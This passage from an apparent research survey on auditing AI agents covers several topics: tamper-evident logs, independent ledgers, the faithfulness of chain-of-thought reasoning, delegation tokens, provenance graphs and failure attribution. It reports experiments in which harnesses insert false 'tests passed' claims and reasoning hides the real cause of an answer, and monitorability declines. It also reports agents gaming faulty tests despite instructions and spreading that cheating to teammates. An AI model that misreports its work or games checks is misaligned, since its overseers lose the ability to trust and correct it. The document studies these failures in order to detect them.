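
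A more promising approach is to make omissions impossible. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls a log complete "by construction" if the software can't let an action take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry. Rhodes and Kang pursue the same goal by giving a single component all the passwords and keys needed to change things in the outside world. Every change must then go through that component, and a recorder logs it before it takes effect.

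An outsider still has to know that the company runs this software and that no other program has a key. Rhodes and Kang treat this as an assumption about the company's setup, with its own chance of failure, rather than something cryptography guarantees. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest special hardware that could prove which program is running, but leave this to future work.

### Falsified records that passed their own check

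Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much an outsider can learn from the records that agents' harnesses write today. In the November 2026 version, they examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that nobody could alter in normal operation, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen, including Codex, had no such log.

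A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. No human rechecked the verdicts on this property, and the survey leaves out products whose code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, stating that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain correctly verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

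Records can also be misleading without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records were missing calls because of this or a similar rejection. In total, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 that they hadn't altered. All 33 looked complete and orderly, and nearly all came from SWE-agent.

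### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Agent records help readers identify software faults. In 140 runs on coding tasks, three AI models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of cases when they had the agent's record, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. But a reader who correctly explains a fault may not notice that part of the record is false.

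To test this, Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records by removing a message, rewriting one, or adding a fake one. They kept improving the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better, at 60.9%. In the main test, each reader then saw one copy at a time.

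| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude and DeepSeek missed half of the alterations, and the people missed nearly two-thirds. Gemini caught far more but also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. If false records are rare, even Claude, which wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

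The people were 20 volunteers who knew the researchers, so professional investigators might do better, and so might newer models. Omissions, however, leave readers very little evidence. Dai and colleagues asked two models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude did much better on the invented sentence, which it detected all 14 times. That sentence reported a test run, but the record contained no output from it, which a suspicious reader could notice. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 records with the invented sentence, the same number as among the honest ones.

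The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark those that met this standard. Claude marked 87% of its quotations, while a mechanical check found that 69% qualified. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. A regulator who uses a model to review transcripts therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own rating of how well supported its findings are.

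### Comparing the record with a second writer's

To test whether a company's books are complete, accountants start from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and check that the books contain the matching entry. Zhao proposes that guidance on agents require the same kind of check. For every kind of consequential action, the company would name a second system that also records the action, such as a mail gateway, and regularly compare that system's record with the agent's.

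Dai and colleagues built a second logger for coding agents, outside the harness's control. A harness has to send requests to a model, and to run programs and change files, so they placed logging software at both points. It stored every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. This took about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for reading each harness's format.

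An auditor compares this outside ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and entries found only in the record were invented or rewritten. In the aider experiment, this comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed. It also revealed SWE-agent's missing tool calls, which the researchers hadn't been looking for.

The strongest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model. The researchers set all their comparison rules before the first run, so they couldn't adjust the rules to fit the results. They then altered copies of 66 records.

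| Type of alteration | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invented message | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten message | 16 of 17 |
| Omitted message | 29 of 30 |
| Total | 64 of 66 |

The comparison wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted those entries. Fixing the rules in advance mattered a great deal. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand. The false alarms fell to one only after the researchers added more exceptions.

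With zero false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%, by the same calculation as for clean runs. Later runs with two more harnesses, under the same rules, produced no false alarms on 56 clean records and caught 52 of 56 alterations.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert falsehoods that they would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. The researchers changed one line so that each sentence in the ledger could match only one in the record, and the next 50 attempts all failed. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

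The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, but the researchers' own version used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What a second writer still cannot see

A second writer records only what passes through the points it monitors. Dai and colleagues blocked every other network connection during the GPT-5.5 runs, so the agents couldn't reach the model or the internet by another route. An agent in an ordinary office may have access to a browser, several accounts and a colleague's shared folder, and could bypass the ledger through any of them.

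Even at those points, the ledger misses some things. The last tool result in a run often isn't sent back to the model, so the message log doesn't include it. The program log records only whether the program reported success or failure. One of the two alterations that went undetected in the GPT-5.5 test was a rewrite of such a final tool result.

The comparison also doesn't cover the instructions that the harness sends to the model, because no second writer recorded what the user typed. If a harness invented an instruction and attributed it to the user, the ledger would show that the model received it, but not that the user never wrote it. In a dispute over who asked for an action, the auditor would need a separate record from the user's side.

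A ledger entry also doesn't prove that the statement it records is true. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed test result into a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of messages contained the same false result as the record, and a model that read the ledger accepted it. The log of programs had recorded the failure separately, which exposed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failed result to hide. There is no such easy check for an agent's statement that it read a contract carefully.

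The experiments cover five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes. They offer little guidance on agents that negotiate with people or run for weeks.

Finally, the second writer has to be independent of whoever is under suspicion. If one company keeps both the agent's log and the ledger, it can rewrite both records so that they agree. Dai and colleagues guarded against this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A business that rents a model from another company could offer an auditor the same check, but an AI developer that runs agents on its own model could not, because it is also the provider.

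## Does a record of the system's reasoning show why it acted?

A second writer's record can confirm that an agent paid a refund, but it may not show why the agent paid ten times the approved amount. Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can save that text along with the tool calls, so an auditor might look for the explanation there. Arguably, auditors can also do without an explanation if they can see what every agent did.

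### A design that leaves each agent a black box

Craig Kaplan's white paper for the company iQ, *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), makes that case. It proposes building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, by connecting many AI agents and people in a network where they solve problems together, instead of training one enormous model.

In Kaplan's hybrid system, each agent may be a black box whose inner workings nobody can follow, but all the agents work through a common "symbolic architecture" of explicit rules and representations that people can read. The idea comes from the rule-based AI programs of earlier decades. Anyone could inspect how those programs worked, but their designers could never write down enough knowledge to make them broadly useful. In the hybrid, trained models supply the knowledge and the symbolic architecture coordinates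 the work. The people in the network teach the agents and vote on the system's ethics.

Suppose such a network handled a loan application. An auditor might read that one agent proposed a refusal, a second agent checked the applicant's income, and a bank employee approved the result, without learning how either agent's model reached its output. Kaplan argues that this is enough by comparing it to society, where laws regulate how people behave and people can live together safely without knowing how each brain processes information.

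If Kaplan is right, auditors can avoid an unsolved problem and still do their work when an agent's account of itself is false. The argument fits some audits well. In Zhao's example, the email to the press address broke the firm's policy whatever the agent's reasons were.

The white paper reports no test of the design or of the argument, so for now the claim that the architecture is "completely auditable" is supported only by its designer's assertion. The paper mentions an earlier iQ system that pooled the intelligence of many participants for a hedge fund, which ranked in the top ten in 2018, but the fund's returns don't show whether an outsider could audit the system. Kaplan also has a commercial interest in the design. iQ's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten pending applications on this family of inventions.

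### Where the comparison with society breaks down

Laws mostly concern conduct. A speeding driver pays the fine whatever the reason. But the law treats some identical acts differently depending on the reason for them. A killing may be murder or an accident, and an employer who turns down a woman may have discriminated against her or may have preferred a better-qualified applicant. Kaplan is right that courts can decide such cases without examining anyone's brain, but they still need evidence about the person's reasons, which they get from letters, witnesses and the person's other actions.

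Because people differ, one bank clerk's dishonesty is little evidence about the other clerks. But a network might run thousands of agents on the same model, and whatever led one of them to a bad decision would probably affect the rest. An auditor who knows only that an agent broke a rule, and not why, can't tell which other decisions to recheck.

The readable structure can ensure that a second agent checks the applicant's income before the bank refuses the loan, but it can't ensure that the check is sound, because the check happens inside a black box. Like any second writer, the structure also records only what passes through it.

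O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the opposite view to Kaplan's in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. Experiments are needed to find out whether auditors can get evidence of an agent's reasons.

### What models write before they answer

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering or using a tool. The model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so the text can help it reach the answer, much as sums on scrap paper help a person.

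*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often treat as interchangeable: the model's internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a summary the provider releases in its place, and the explanation the user sees. A summary may leave out the hesitations and corrections in the raw text and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

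Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't observe that computation directly, so they often add something to the prompt that could influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added hints, such as "the answer is C", to questions. If a model picks C with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, the models typically wrote a plausible justification that didn't mention the hint. In another test, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that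 it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce that answer.

An auditor who read only those justifications would have got the reason wrong most of the time. But hinted questions make it easy for a model to leave the hint out of its reasoning, because it can copy the answer without any working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two teams who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a long chain of thought isn't necessarily informative.

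In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations recommended that developers invest in monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

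### What the 2026 experiments found

The warning proved right within about a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a "substantial decrease" in how much a reader can learn from the model's chain of thought.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a maths problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. Sol saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI then compared Sol's answers with the known ones.

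Readers who could see the reasoning did substantially better than readers who saw only actions, so the chain of thought still contains evidence that the actions lack. But readers learned less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap largely closed in three of the test sets when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

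Two other test sets still showed a gap at those lengths. In one set, made up of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. Yet Astra's final answers on the same questions cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answers, since each may show a cause that is missing from the other.

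Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but the argument that a model must write down its reasoning to do difficult work applies to fewer tasks than it did in 2025.

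Even a chain of thought that contains the right information may not help a reader who can't judge it. Li and colleagues had three models examine software for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution. On a held-out set of 59 tasks, its grades for one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, were right 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have achieved by grading every analysis "correct". Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

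In one mistake, the jury unanimously accepted an explanation that hidden null characters caused a program to copy too much text. This was impossible because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character. Two people who graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed moderately well, so the task was not hopeless. The jury consisted of older models and the samples are small, but the result is a warning to any regulator who plans to have software read reasoning.

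There is weak evidence of some link between DeepSeek-14B's stated reasoning and its answers. Li and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with whether the model's reasoning identified a flaw. When they suppressed this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for patterns chosen at random. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

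*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that unfaithful final steps in a model's stated reasoning were more common when the model was uncertain of its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets tested. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to whether the answer was correct, so an auditor can't treat a right answer as evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful. In hiring or lending, the uncertain cases are likely to be those near the cut-off, where a rejected applicant has most reason to ask for an explanation.

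*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a readable chain of thought can mislead and a test for each.

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the space to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected |
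| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish results for all three. In October 2026, they found that none of the leading developers published all three.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

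A chain of thought can also drift from ordinary language. When OpenAI reported a case of misconduct by its agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. These help readers, but an outside investigator would want the original too, because the interpretations are the company's reading of the evidence. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate how readable the reasoning is on a fixed scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already publishes a similar rating. The company considers the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model legible, though "more challenging" to monitor than that of earlier models.

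The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs. Better basic training and some design changes increased how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

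Providers may also withhold the text. In May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the raw text. Anthropic's software could return full reasoning, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings, and it returned nothing by default for the Fable and Mythos models. A business that rents a model may therefore have no original reasoning to give an auditor. If its log has a "reasoning" field, the log should also record whether that field contains the raw text or another model's summary.

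The providers' reasons for withholding the raw text have some merit. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers set a precedent by giving METR raw chains of thought for a risk assessment in early 2026.

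### Finding a cause by experiment

An auditor who doubts the stated reason can change the suspected cause and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* Their software collects 30 responses to each prompt. An investigating model looks for odd behaviour in them, then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

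In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. Its instructions included a rule to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule the model pointed out that the file was missing. A company could fix this by deleting one line, but an auditor who looked only at the tool call would probably never find that line.

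A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another model predict the effect of an edit, but none improved on predictions from the transcript alone. For now, changing the prompt and counting the results is more dependable than using any of those tools.

The method reveals causes across many runs, but an auditor often wants to know about a single run. If renaming the inputs had reduced the errors only from 26 to 18, about two-thirds of the errors would have happened anyway, and nobody could say whether the names had caused a particular one. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured outcomes.

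### Why a rerun may not reproduce the original

All such experiments require the auditor to recreate the conditions of the original run, which is difficult. Most models generate text partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even with this randomness turned off, because the provider's computers process many customers' requests together and the size of the group affects how the arithmetic is rounded. A model on the auditor's own machine can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time and starts from the same random seed. Providers also change their models, so *NovaFabric* (2026) treats a prompt rerun a month later as a new experiment.

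The software around the model can also make a run hard to reproduce. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs and re-executed the code the agents had written, without rerunning the model. With the declared settings restored, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed output, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to about four, so the effects on the database were much easier to reproduce than the exact text. But in one pair of runs, an identical request got an identical response and changed the database differently, which an auditor who compared only the messages would have missed.

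*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists what a log must preserve for a fair attempt. Adding the stored tool results, an auditor would need:

- the exact model version, with the settings that the harness requested and those it actually sent;
- the full prompt, including standing instructions and tool definitions;
- every tool result, and the state of the files and databases at the start;
- the software that interpreted the model's output, and the rule for when to stop.

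A random seed is worth storing, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on a second run. If the agent makes a different tool call the second time, the stored tool results won't match it, and the auditor must decide in advance how to handle that.

Another approach replays a run without calling the model. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the software saves every response from the model and the tools, then feeds them back in during the replay. This reproduces the run exactly and can show whether the harness handled the responses correctly, but not whether the model would make the same choice again. If the provider has withdrawn the model, an outsider may have no way to test this.

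### Which audit questions need reasons

OpenAI's tests in the Astra report indicate that, for many severe kinds of misconduct, a highly destructive action is incriminating enough by itself. OpenAI contrasts this with poor performance on a safety test, where a model's actions may look the same whether it failed deliberately or lacked the ability.

| Audit question | Does the auditor need reasons? |
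|---|---|
| Did a person approve this payment? | No. Records of the payment and the approval settle it |
| Did the agent delete files outside its permissions? | No. The permissions and the deletion settle it |
| Does the software accept fewer women than men? | No. The outcomes for many applicants show the gap |
| Did this applicant's sex lower her score? | Yes. Rerunning the case with only that detail changed is better evidence than the stated reasoning |
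| Did the agent fail a test deliberately? | Yes. Its actions may fit either answer |
| Will the same fault appear in other cases? | Usually. The auditor has to know what triggers it |

Kaplan's argument works for the first three questions, and a regulator can make it apply to more cases by writing rules about conduct. "No payment without a recorded approval" is much easier to enforce than "no payment in bad faith". For the other three questions, the chain of thought is best used as a lead. If it includes a proposal to skip an approval, an investigator can check whether the agent did so. If it contains nothing suspicious, the investigator learns much less, because it often omits what influenced the model.

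## Who did what when many people and AI agents share the work?

Before asking why an agent did something, an investigator has to establish which agent did it. That gets harder when a job passes through several agents and companies. In a hypothetical example, Rosa, who is organising a conference, asks a planning agent to arrange the catering. The planning agent has a registration agent count the meals, then sends the caterer a link to the list. The caterer's ordering agent turns the list into a kitchen order, which Leo, the kitchen manager, approves. Twelve guests need nut-free meals, but the order includes only two, and a guest falls ill.

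### One job, several logs

The organiser and the caterer each log what their own agents do, but entries in one log are hard to match with entries in the other. The job is W-77 in the organiser's log and order 5120 in the caterer's. The ordering agent has a different name in each, and the two companies' clocks may be several minutes apart.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a "trust zone" as a region where systems share identities, logging formats and rules. Rosa's two agents work in the same zone, so one engineer could probably trace a task between them, but the caterer's systems are outside that zone.

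A shared identifier helps investigators connect log entries from different agents. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole job, one for the current task and one for the task that led to it. It also names the agents that made and received the request. If the ordering agent copied the job's identifier, W-77, into its own entries, an investigator could find everything about the job with one search. The task identifiers would show which task led to which, even if the clocks were out of sync.

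*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that the linked entries in an activity trail have to show who started the job and with what permissions, which agent delegated to which, which agent read which data, and which agent combined which results. A log of individual tool calls may well leave out how the agents combined the results.

However, any program can write "W-77" in a log, so the number doesn't prove that Rosa asked for anything.

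### Signed permission to act

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove it. They extend OpenID Connect, a standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, so that an agent can carry three digital tokens:

- a user token, which identifies the person;
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits;
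- a delegation token, which the person signs to authorise the agent, and which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes.

The delegation token can also state the limits of the task, an expiry time and an address for audit records. Rosa's token might let the planning agent spend up to €5,000 on catering until Friday. The caterer would check the token before accepting the order, and Rosa would find it hard to deny later that she gave permission. In a position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), the same group argues that companies could start using such tokens immediately because they work with existing login systems.

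A description of an agent's limits can matter as much as a description of its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the available information. If the agent had instead presented a token stating that it couldn't process video, the portal could have prompted a person to review the recording.

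It is harder to tell who did what when an agent delegates in turn, as the planning agent did to the registration agent. Each agent in the chain should receive narrower permissions than the one before, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The registration agent needs to read registrations but doesn't need to spend €5,000. In April 2026, though, *AI Identity* reported that no widely used token format carried a chain of delegation that others could verify cryptographically. The service at the end of a chain can often identify only the agent that holds the credential, not the person who started the job.

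Even a perfect chain of tokens proves only who had permission to act, and in the catering case every agent had permission for everything it did. Nian and colleagues point out that tracing who caused an outcome is a separate and still largely unsolved problem.

### A provenance graph of the catering job

To trace a cause, an investigator needs to know what each step used and produced. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general format for recording this in *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). The format distinguishes entities (such as a file), activities (such as writing an order) and agents, which bear some responsibility for what happens. An agent can be a person or a program, so Leo and the ordering agent fit in the same graph. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the format to the workings of AI agents.

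The main links in the catering graph are:

| Kind of link | What it records | Whose log |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The planning agent acted for Rosa | Organiser |
| Delegation | The registration agent acted for the planning agent | Organiser |
| Delegation | The ordering agent acted for Leo | Caterer |
| Generation | The registration agent's Monday count produced version 1 of the meal list, with 2 nut-free meals | Organiser |
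| Generation | Its Wednesday count, after late registrations, produced version 2, with 12 | Organiser |
| Usage | The ordering agent read version 1 | Caterer |
| Generation | The ordering agent wrote a kitchen order with 2 nut-free meals | Caterer |
| Usage | Leo's approval referred to that order | Caterer |

The registration agent counted correctly both times, and the ordering agent accurately copied the list it had read. If the logs are complete, the failure was that nobody told the caterer about the new version. The planning agent handled contact with the caterer on Rosa's behalf. Under the standard's definition of delegation, the person who delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The graph can't show how much responsibility Rosa keeps, or whether she should have told the agent to watch for late registrations.

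Now suppose the caterer's log shows only that the ordering agent read "the meal list", without the version. Both versions have the same file name. The organiser's log puts the update at 10:01 on Wednesday, and the caterer's log puts the reading at 10:03, but the clocks may be five minutes apart. Two histories fit these records:

- the ordering agent read version 1 just before the update and copied it correctly, so the failure was on the organiser's side;
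- the ordering agent read version 2 and wrote 2 instead of 12, so the failure was on the caterer's side.

All the other links in the trail are intact, so an investigator can still show who delegated to whom and who approved the order, but not which company's agent made the mistake. If the ordering agent's harness had logged one more field, a hash of the file it read, anyone could have settled this by comparing it with the hashes of the two versions.

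If the link between Rosa and the planning agent were lost, the cause of the mistake would still be clear, but nobody could show that the agent had authority to order the food.

Even a complete graph can mislead about where a result came from. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't come from that paint. If the ordering agent had opened both version 1 and last year's order, which also had two nut-free meals, the graph would contain two possible sources for the number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes extra links to show whether one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another, which the 2013 standard can't directly express. Somebody has to compare the contents to add such a link, so it reflects a judgement and not just what happened.

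Nian and colleagues propose a measure of complete responsibility chains, which suits a job that passes along a single line. They say an investigator has to recover a whole section of the graph when several agents jointly produce an outcome.

### How well can software find the mistake?

Finding the step that caused a failure is hard even when the log is complete. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible in each of 184 cases.

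The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ′ is the run after the correction, the mistake is decisive when Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes qualify, the researchers treat the earliest as the cause.

At best, the methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the logs of Magentic-One, a more elaborate, hand-designed system, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents ran on GPT-4o and the strongest models used to read the logs were ones such as OpenAI's o1.

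The experts also found the task difficult. They spent about 84 hours on it in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so some of the answers treated as correct were negotiated. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) likewise notes that people who label such failures often disagree.

A later method, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), uses a small specialised program to give each step an error score, instead of asking a language model to read the whole log. On the same dataset, it found the failing step more often than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. The score depends partly on where a step falls in the log, so the program may do less well on logs where mistakes tend to occur elsewhere.

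According to *DCFA* (2026), methods that rely on a language model's own reasoning are particularly weak on long logs. *DCFA* first maps how the steps depend on one another, which is close to building a provenance graph after the fact. This would be easier if the harness had already recorded the links.

An investigator should check how the developers of an automated failure attribution method measure its success. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, since an agent may act many times in one run. With three agents, a random guess would name the right one a third of the time.

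Looking for a single cause is also a problem, because several steps in one run may each count as decisive, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts. In the catering case, either a message from the planning agent or a phone call from Leo to check the number would have prevented the failure. *DCFA* regards the earliest mistake as the most useful place to make a repair, so choosing it makes sense for engineers. But a court might care more about who had the last good chance to prevent the harm. *ASCon* (2026) avoids choosing a single cause by predicting a set of faulty agents, with the steps and type of failure for each.

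These tools can help investigators decide where to look first, but they are not enough to establish fault. In *Who Broke the System?*, a language model reads the log and estimates whether a correction would have changed the outcome. An investigator who can rerun the job with the correction has better evidence.

### When one agent's cheating spreads

In all these experiments, the researchers assume that some agent made a mistake that others inherited. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why blaming one agent may miss most of the problem. It reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

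Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Each agent was instructed not to write special code to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the test required.

Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds. Each team had a shared file containing each teammate's previous submission, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

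| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Team instructions and an empty shared file | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The high rate with an empty file came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. So the person who wrote the sentence had a large effect on the result, though an auditor looking for the first faulty step would have named an agent.

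In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 cheated themselves. After a warning from an honest teammate, only 20% of agents cheated if the shared file had no labels, but 82% cheated if it showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Some agents had cheated before any of their neighbours did, so an investigator couldn't trace every case back to the planted cheater.

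Some of the blame for an agent's cheating may belong to the example it saw. In a further experiment with team instructions, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. When that number went from zero to one, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. This suggests that about 54% of Luna's cheating after seeing one cheat, and about 90% of GPT-4.1's, would not have happened without the example. Nobody can tell from these rates whether a particular Luna agent would have cheated anyway.

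But the surroundings don't explain everything. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A company that chose a more easily influenced model would bear some responsibility for that choice. (The ranking of models may depend on the task, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.)

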